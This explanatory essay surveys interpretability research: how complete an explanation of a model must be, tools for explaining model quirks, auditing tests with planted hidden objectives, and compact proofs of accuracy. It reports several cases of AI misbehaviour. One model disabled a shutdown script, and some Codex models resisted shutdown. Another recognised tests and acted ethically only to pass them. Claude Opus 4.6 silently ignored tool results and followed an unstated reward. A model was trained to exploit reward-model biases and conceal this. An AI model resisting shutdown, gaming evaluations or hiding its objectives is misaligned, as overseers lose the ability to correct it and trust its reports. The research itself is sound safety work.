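The same experiment gives 82% when measured by the net change in loss, but 45% when measured by the size of the change on each token, whether the loss rises or falls. The gap is large because the head does harm on almost as many tokens as it helps. Suppose the head lowers the loss by 3 on one token and raises it by 2 on another, for a net benefit of 1. An explanation in which the head lowers the loss by 1 on the first token and has no effect on the second gets the net benefit right, so it scores 100%. But it is off by 2 on each token, a total error of 4 out of a total effect of 5, so it scores 20% when measured token by token.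 Explaining when the head does harm adds little to the net score.

Scores also fell when the account became more specific. The 76.9% version used the model's own attention to decide how strongly the head suppresses each word. When McDougall and colleagues tried to calculate that attention from the model's predictions alone, they explained 25%. They reached 61% by counting related forms of a word together, such as "prison" and "prisons", and by fitting two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens, so this version has roughly 100,000 fitted numbers. In the dialogue, Nanda gave 30–40% for a more specific account of this kind.

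Shlegeris replied that 30–40% is not a complete explanation, and that explanations might need "many nines of reliability". Another reason not to treat 76.9% as the share of the head's behaviour explained is that many other heads in the last layers scored above 50% under similar restrictions, although copy suppression is not their main function. However, when McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of cases where the head helped most, 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. Nanda said that most of the rest appeared to be variants of it.

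The remainder also had a pattern. In 57 of 6,000 cases the model's predictions under the 61% version were still far from the original ones, and in 39 of those the head was attending most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues infer that their formula often fails to detect when the head should suppress a name. This suggests a gap in the account of copy suppression more than a separate function of the head.

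### The last few per cent of performance

Most of a language model's improvement over crude guessing comes from things that weak models also do, such as basic grammar. In the dialogue, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued that an explanation can therefore recover most of a strong model's performance without covering anything that makes it strong. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 would have to recover at least about 98% of its performance to predict web text better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Greenblatt put the threshold for a useful explanation of a large model at around 99%, and called both figures rough.

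Suppose that guessing each word by how common it is gives a loss of 7, a weak model has a loss of 2.1 and a strong model has a loss of 2. The strong model improves on guessing by 5 but on the weak model by only 0.1, which is 2% of 5. An explanation that recovers 98% of the strong model's improvement over guessing therefore has a loss of 2.1, the same as the weak model. One that recovers 90% has a loss of 2.5, which is worse than the weak model's.

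Nanda found this argument compelling but questioned what the 2% consists of. GPT-4's advantage probably varies from word to word. It may be much better in a few crucial places and about the same elsewhere, so an explanation could cover those places without having a high average score. Greenblatt had allowed for this, but pointed out that the score would not show whether an explanation covered them, since one that scores 90% might include what is special about GPT-4 while one that scores 99% might miss it.

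One way around the problem is to choose inputs on which the strong model does much better than the weak one. Greenblatt's example was a set of interview-level programming problems of which GPT-4 solves 50% and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that solved 40% would cover two thirds of the gap, and to do so it would have to describe abilities that GPT-3.5 lacked. Shlegeris proposed a similar project to Nanda but expected it to fail, because it would be much harder than anything interpretability researchers had done.

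### Rare cases

A quirk can matter a great deal even if it barely affects average performance. The AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule gets right, and questions whether terabytes of weights could fit into a paragraph. Shortening an explanation removes those cases first, and they are often the risky ones. The essay cites the psychologist Bob Rehder, who has argued that explaining things leads people to look for general patterns and can make them overlook exceptions.

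The essay concludes that researchers should study high-level patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits. Its argument about rare cases does not support this, because a high-level description also leaves out exceptions, probably more of them. The argument is better understood as a warning about short explanations in general.

Scoring an explanation by how often it matches the model's outputs has the same problem, because that score is also an average. If a model acts as a helpful assistant on all but one input in a million, and does serious harm on that one, the description "It is a helpful assistant" matches it on 99.9999% of inputs. A test of the description on 10,000 random inputs would have about a 1% chance of including a harmful case.

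One reply is that nobody proposes to rely on a description of behaviour. An explanation that recovers 99.9% of the loss using internal mechanisms, each checked against the network, would be far harder to produce and would reveal far more. A model that was only pretending to be helpful would presumably have to consider, on many ordinary inputs, whether it had a chance to misbehave, and the explanation would have to account for that reasoning. This reply is good for a model that reasons about when to misbehave. It is weaker for a backdoor, a hidden response that someone has trained a model to give when it sees a certain phrase, because the mechanism may be almost inactive until the phrase appears.

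### Can the gist be enough?

Nanda thought that an explanation of an important part of a model, or just the gist of it, might be useful even if it left a lot out. Nanda expects language models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways, and would be surprised if any explanation reached 99%. If safety depended on reaching 99%, Nanda would be notably less optimistic about the field. Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, describes a similar position, that identifying 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time should help, provided other techniques fill the gaps.

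Nanda also argued that the scores may be too low because ablation itself does damage, for example by changing the scale of the activations that later layers receive. Shlegeris asked why anyone should attribute the low scores to ablation when the explanation might be wrong.

Greenblatt suggested telling these two causes apart by retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or by fitting a simple linear correction on top of it. If the loss then returned to normal, the damage would have been superficial. But retraining could also teach the rest of the model whatever the explanation had left out. A linear correction is safer because it has less capacity to learn.

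In the comments on the dialogue, the researchers John Wentworth and Rohin Shah disagreed about whether 99% is achievable. Wentworth thinks researchers should keep investigating the remainder until they reach 99%, as scientists do elsewhere, and blames the shortfall on primitive methods. Shah replied that researchers have tried this, and that with current methods a circuit reaches 99% only by including a large fraction of the model. Shah guesses that the networks themselves are messy and that better methods would therefore not remove the problem. He is also not convinced that interpretability needs 99% to be useful.

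The tests of induction heads give Wentworth some support, since the researchers raised their score a great deal by investigating what was missing. But they did this in a two-layer model, and nobody in the exchange had an example from a large one.

### Explaining the quirks that matter

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the argument for partial understanding further by arguing for a move away from complete reverse-engineering. The team thinks a network has some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks most of the field's successes came from the legible structure, and is willing to ignore the heuristics or bound their effect.

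Unlike ignoring a model's heuristics, bounding their effect would show that they cannot change the output by more than a certain amount. The bound would be worth having even if nobody understood the heuristics.

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and their understanding of what was happening inside the model was very incomplete.

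This shows that partial understanding can be enough to uncover a problem, but it is less clear that it was enough to interpret the result. The subtracted pattern might have contained other concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8% instead of revealing it. The DeepMind team does not think this happened but considers it important to check, which would require understanding the pattern better.

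Another of its examples needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems, and sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished, occasionally even after being told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The research organisation Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted under the same instruction, so the explanation does not apply to every model with this quirk.

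In both cases the researchers were explaining a quirk. Researchers who take the pragmatic approach explain the quirks that seem dangerous and leave the rest unexplained, which works only if someone has already noticed the dangerous ones.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal statement by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of full understanding. It argues that if nobody knows why a safety measure works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. The post compares this to changing a program's settings at random until it runs. It also acknowledges that the goal is far away, since every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding researchers can devise. A commenter replied that the goal is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the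 model invalidates the answer.

### Which purposes require the quirks?

Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, and can measure whether it has changed, does not need to explain all the model's quirks. In the comments on the dialogue, Sam Marks gives an example that uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The task was to classify images of birds in a dataset whose misleading correlations let a classifier score well by relying on the wrong features. Researchers got a general sense of which attention heads dealt with texture, colour or location, and ablated those that seemed most likely to respond to the misleading features. The remaining model generalised as they wanted. Greenblatt suspects that this worked because the task is easy enough for a model to do even with a substantial part of it removed.

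Repairing a known fault requires explaining little besides that fault, but forecasting a model's performance requires a fuller explanation. If a model gets 953 of 1,000 questions right, someone told only that "it does the task correctly" would expect 1,000. Counting the errors would correct that forecast, but would not help with new data that has a different mix of questions. Suppose 40 of the 47 errors come from a fault that affects questions containing two very similar numbers, and a new set of 1,000 questions has twice as many of these. Someone who knew about the fault would expect about 80 errors from it and 7 others, so roughly 913 right answers, while someone who had only counted errors would still expect 953.

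How complete an explanation must be for safety depends largely on whether the aim is to find dangerous behaviour or to rule it out. Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the dialogue, suggested that a partial explanation could serve as a warning sign. If features associated with deception become active when someone asks a model an innocent question, this is worth knowing even if most deception would go undetected. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that simpler methods, such as questioning the model or training a probe, would be a better way to get such evidence, but they did not claim that getting it would require a complete explanation.

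Ruling out dangerous behaviour is much harder, because the mechanism responsible could be in the part that nobody has explained. Suppose researchers understand a fraction *f* of a model's components, and that any one of *k* components would be enough to reveal the mechanism. If the explained components were a random sample, the chance of missing it would be about

(1 − *f*)ᵏ.

The chance of missing a dangerous mechanism is about one in a thousand if half the model is explained and ten components would reveal the mechanism, and one in ten if 90% is explained and only one component would reveal it. But researchers make most progress on the parts that are easiest to understand, so the explained components are not a random sample. If the mechanism consists of the messy heuristics that the DeepMind team is willing to ignore, the chance of missing it could be close to 1 however high *f*, the fraction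 explained, is.

The two sides of the dialogue largely agreed on this point. Nanda was pessimistic about proving a model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is deceptive, and thought this would require something like 99.9% coverage. Greenblatt doubted that even 100% would be enough if the explanation were a huge program, because a reader could understand every line and still not foresee how the lines would interact.

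## What has been found by explaining particular quirks?

Someone who asks why a model has a quirk may want to know what in the prompt triggers it, what happens inside the network, or what in training caused it. Researchers look for the first by editing the prompt, the second by intervening on the network's activations, and the third by searching the training data and rewards. Finding one cause often leaves the other two unknown.

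From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company found the reason. Part of the reason was a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose, which added an instruction in the prompt to be playful. Only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses used this personality, but they contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as common per response with the Nerdy prompt as without it.

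The Nerdy prompt could not explain the goblins in responses generated without it. OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs on the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour the outputs with creatures. OpenAI applied this reward only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from responses with the prompt to those without it, and that reusing the model's own outputs as training data can reinforce such a habit. This evidence was enough to identify which reward to remove, but it does not show what changed inside the network or why a style rewarded under one prompt carried over to others.

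A smaller case connects a quirk to the prompt and the model's internals, but not to training. Isaac Kauvar of Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. Without the instruction, it gave the right answer, 3√3. In the circuit Kauvar traced, features for preschool-age children activate features for role-playing as a child, which strengthen the response "I don't know". When Kauvar amplified a single feature for children speaking and asked the model its age, it answered that it was five. A feature for hard problems also contributes to the "I don't know" response. It is inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answers correctly even when told it is a preschooler.

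### Finding quirks in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated the search for causes in the prompt. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. Sample. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single response.
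3. Investigate. An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and uses the same yes-or-no question to measure how much the rate of the behaviour has changed.
4. Verify. A judge model reads the record and scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2. In one, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two operations give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

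| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment explains what the two parameters do | 73% |
| The rest of the script disappears | 93% |

The agent concluded that the two names together suggest the limits of a range, and that this influences Gemma's answer more than the arithmetic, which Gemma often does correctly before misstating the result. The explanation can be used to predict the effect of other names. But it covers only the prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations do not describe the model's internal computation or the training data behind a behaviour. Gemma may have been trained on many functions in which "max" really was the upper limit, but testing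 that would require examining its training.

Some of the causes would be hard to guess from the model's own account. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "love" in place of "hooked on", the story remained a comedy.

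Karvonen and colleagues trust the measured effects of the edits more than the explanations, many of which they expect to be partly wrong or incomplete. An edit can also change more than the agent intended, so for their main tests they discarded edits that altered several things at once. They also discarded edits whose effects they could not reproduce. Each check removed about 10% of cases. A stricter filter removed explanations too vague to predict anything, such as a loose association between a story's setting and a character's name.

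### Do tools that read activations help?

These experiments also provide a way to test interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false if the change was at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the agent had chosen to test those edits.

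A predictor model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the studied model's activations. The sparse autoencoder lists active features with short descriptions, the activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, and the natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free text. This tests counterfactual simulatability, with the tool's output serving as the explanation.

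The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
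| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools also did not help with Qwen3-8B or when the predictor could make more queries. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool, but it found none.

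The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from those that only encode it, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

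In another case the same tool misled the predictor. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned but which was the default value in the description of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had recalled one and that changing the default would make little difference. It lowered its estimate from 0.56 to 0.32, but changing the default eliminated the behaviour.

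The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. It gave weaker supporting clues for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but these added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. The tool also made the predictor more likely to predict no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

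One limitation of the test is that anyone able to run the model could get the right answer by making the edit. The test stands in for questions that no clean edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected it was being tested. The predictors were also not allowed to intervene on activations, since that would come close to running the experiment, so the result does not cover steering or other methods that change what happens inside the model. The highest achievable score is unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the missing causal links are in the activations, where better tools could find them, or whether finding them requires tracing circuits or examining the weights.

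In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of their quirks were simple, such as coding mistakes. More sophisticated behaviours might have clearer internal representations. Anthropic uses similar tools in the reports it publishes with new models, for example to support the claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a claim about causes. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive evidence when they rest on tool outputs alone. This is reasonable, because these tools, like probes, show only what is represented in the model, not whether it causes the behaviour.

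### Training a model to predict its own quirks

Karvonen and colleagues then used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed two models their own conversations and trained them to say whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. The larger model had served as its own investigator, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger one.

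Both models improved substantially on new claims, including claims about conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that was not used in training. They came within 0.03 of the score Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations. They also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, a task they had not been trained on. In one version, the user asked who was at fault in a personal dispute and stated an opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave this answer in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model still rarely gave this answer after training, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

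The models may have learned to predict themselves without insight into their own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment gave the same result. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, and an earlier study found that these same two models showed privileged access on a task with hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. Perhaps a model must first learn its general habits, and the behaviours were so varied that the training data ran out before it could learn anything more.

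Training the models to write explanations was less successful. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On CHIVE's own cases, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models confidently proposed specific edits in their explanations, but these edits often did not have the effects described.

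### Harm pressure in multiple-choice questions

Tracing a quirk inside the network can test ideas that prompt edits cannot. Goel and colleagues at Anthropic knew from the start that a statement of harmful intent in the prompt reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku to guessing on two-option questions. They wanted to find out whether the model still recognised the right answer and, if so, what stopped it from answering correctly.

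A feature that normally marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, which suggests that the model had not come to treat the wrong answer as true. The attention heads that pick out the answer often attended to the wrong option. This is evidence against the model having selected the right option and reversed its choice in a late layer, because the heads should then still have attended to the right option.

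The interference therefore occurs in the attention heads. The researchers' "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with features that detect harmful phrases, which lowers the attention those phrases receive. At a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had no significant interaction with the features for correct answers. The mechanism seems to turn attention away from text that looks harmful, whether or not it is correct. This is also consistent with the model's accuracy being close to guessing. With only two options, a model that reliably identified the right answer and avoided it would score close to zero.

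Suppressing the refusal feature had restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers also amplified the harm-detection feature on the wrong option to make it look more harmful to the model, which raised accuracy to 81%. But suppressing that feature on the right option did not reliably help, although the simple account predicts that it should. Perhaps the model combines signs of harm from many features and layers, so suppressing one feature leaves enough of the other signs in place. The refusal feature also interacts with parts of the activations that the researchers' features do not capture.

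How training produced the quirk is also unknown. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, answered every question correctly despite the harmful statements. Later training must therefore have introduced the behaviour, either by building a new mechanism or by repurposing an existing one. A similar interaction helps stop the model from attending to a list of symptoms when a user wants a diagnosis, so harm pressure may be a side effect of a more general way of declining requests.

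### Reading quirks in Claude Opus 4.6

The natural-language autoencoder that failed to help CHIVE's predictors had earlier contributed to several investigations at Anthropic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two language models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One turns an activation into a text description, and the other is trained to recover the activation from that text. Training rewards how accurately the activation is recovered rather than whether the description is true, and the descriptions often contain invented details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many tokens and check them by other means.

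Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflicting result. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer while reading the question and later relied on that instead of the tool's output. The descriptions mentioned deception only where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

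Researchers checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature affects an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the question, and it had a larger estimated effect on the answer than a feature for 92 that was active on the tool's result. This supports the claim that Claude calculated the answer in advance, though changing the stored answer and watching the output would be a more direct test. It doesn't explain why Claude didn't mention the mismatch, since its instructions required accurate reporting. Claude was also told that the user couldn't see tool outputs, which may have contributed. Editing the prompt could test this.

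Another quirk in the same model allowed a stronger test. Claude Opus 4.6 gives an odd number when a user asks for one. But when the prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The autoencoder's descriptions did mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, converted the original and edited versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random change. Since they edited only the reward, this is good evidence that the model used its representation of the reward to choose a number. However, the behaviour depends on the size of the reward and does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

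In another case, internal evidence led the researchers to a likely cause in training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. It seemed to keep treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the examples caused the behaviour, and retraining the model without them could confirm it.

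Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tool contributed to discoveries like these. They described four behaviours from the autoencoder paper, including the language switching and the ignored tool result, to two older models whose training data predated the paper. For every behaviour, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60% of attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. Still, if plausible causes are this easy to think of, most of the difficulty is in finding out which one is right.

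### Quirks planted for auditing tests

In an auditing test, researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and see whether people or AI agents can find it. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the quirk. Tools that read activations have often been useful in these tests.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It had been trained on documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. Agents using the natural-language autoencoder could discover the objective without seeing the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to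 add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the autoencoder's descriptions referred to known biases of reward models.

Even here, the tools had uneven success. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably help. The natural-language autoencoder helped agents find the objective behind the individual biases, but not significantly more of the biases themselves. When the researchers trained it on a later layer, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models.

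Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results partly to where the evidence is found. A planted quirk often activates concepts that do not belong in the conversation. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for a concept that is active when the model starts its reply but appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is usually something ordinary in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min". Detecting those names in the activations does not help the predictor, which can already see them in the prompt but needs to know whether they affect the model's behaviour.

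The way researchers plant quirks can make them even easier to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received additional training on narrow topics. They compared each model's activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts before and after this training. The average difference revealed the topic. When they added this difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

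An agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only talk to the models at identifying the general purpose of the training, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. The traces appear to be a form of overfitting. When Minder and colleagues removed them, the models did worse on their training material and better on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training greatly reduced the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

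A planted quirk might also be easy to detect because the model shows it so often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train 61 small models, each to have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates. The tools' success still varied widely with the training method, the quirk and the underlying model.

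Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues worked them into the preference data from a model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's outputs. Otherwise, no ranking of the training methods held across quirks, tools and models. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger systems. Still, a tool's success on a planted quirk may depend heavily on how the researchers planted it. CHIVE avoids this problem by using quirks that nobody planted, but it selects quirks whose causes can be revealed by changing the prompt. Neither approach directly tests the tools on natural quirks with hidden causes, where auditors would need them most.

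## Why does a shorter explanation lose accuracy so quickly?

Most of the explanations of quirks above are short, often a sentence or a small circuit, and nobody measured how much accuracy they lost by being short. Doing so requires measuring both an explanation's length and how closely it matches the model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured both in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by turning explanations into mathematical proofs about a model's accuracy. Although they understood their model well, the accuracy they could guarantee fell from almost 100% to about 30% as the proofs became more compact.

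### Proof as a measure of an explanation

A compact proof pairs a program, which calculates a minimum for a model's accuracy from its weights, with a written argument that this minimum is never too high. If *C*(*M*) is the program's answer for a model *M*, the argument establishes that

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

for every model with the same architecture. The explanation determines which calculations the program can skip. A wrong explanation cannot push the answer above the true accuracy, so it only makes the guarantee uselessly low.

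The written argument is short and covers every model, so nearly all of a proof's length comes from running the program. Gross and colleagues therefore measure length by the number of arithmetic operations, which makes it a measure of compression. The tightness of the guarantee, which is the ratio of guaranteed accuracy to true accuracy, measures faithfulness because the program has to allow for every way the model might differ from the explanation. Only the time needed to check a proof counts, not the time people spend studying the network, as Gross explained in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

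Two extreme ways to prove a model's accuracy require no understanding of the model. The brute-force proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the right answers, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof as long as possible. The trivial proof uses only the fact that accuracy can't be below 0%, which takes no calculation. Stopping the brute-force proof halfway guarantees about half the accuracy for half the work. To show any understanding, an explanation has to guarantee more accuracy than this for the same work.

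Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a worst-case ablation. The program treats whatever the explanation leaves out as if it took the most harmful values possible. Unlike causal scrubbing, this method never credits an explanation for errors that happen to cancel out. But harmless parts of the model also count against the explanation, unless someone can prove, using little compute, that they are harmless.

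### A model that finds the largest number

The task, Max-of-*K*, is to read *K* whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Gross and colleagues mainly used *K* = 4, the longest sequence for which brute force was feasible. This gives 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points, each with one layer, one attention head and no neurons. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

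All the models work in much the same way. The head attends from the last position to all four numbers, with more attention to larger ones. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 40, 39, 20 the 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 39 and the other two get almost none. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

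The order of the numbers barely matters. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, also has only a small effect. By the usual standards of the field, this is a very good explanation.

### What each shortcut costs

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: the brute-force proof, one "cubic" proof and 100 "sub-cubic" ones. The names describe how the computation required grows with the number of possible tokens, here 64. Each sub-cubic strategy combines one of ten ways of limiting errors in the attention scores with one of five ways of handling the direct path, and either uses or omits a trick for combining the parts. The table gives average guarantees for the 151 models.

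| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about how the model works | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The model's separate paths; order hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Numbers far below the largest get little attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Simplified attention | Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplified attention, cheapest error limit | The same, with a rougher limit on what the simplification omits | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
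| The same for attention and the direct path | The last number's direct effect on the output is small | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. For 12, 40, 7, 20, these include 12, 40, 12, 20 and 7, 40, 7, 20. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of 12s and 7s can do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the model gets all the simpler sequences right, it must also get the original right. The program also assumes the most harmful order, so it doesn't have to check each order separately.

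The cubic proof gives a strong guarantee for very little computation. It takes about one four-millionth of the operations of brute force, while running the model on one four-millionth of the inputs would guarantee almost nothing. It also works for longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

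A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it has to treat many of them alike. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, full attention to a smaller number would typically favour some wrong answer by about 43 logits. A number that is one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it contributes about 13 logits. The contribution falls to about 1.1 for a number three below and 0.3 for a number four below, whereas copying the largest number usually favours the right answer by at least 7. When all the other numbers are at least a few steps below the largest, the proof can therefore group them and treat each one as if it were the most harmful in the group. This step alone counts about 6.9% of sequences as failures because their numbers are closer together, even though the model gets most of them right.

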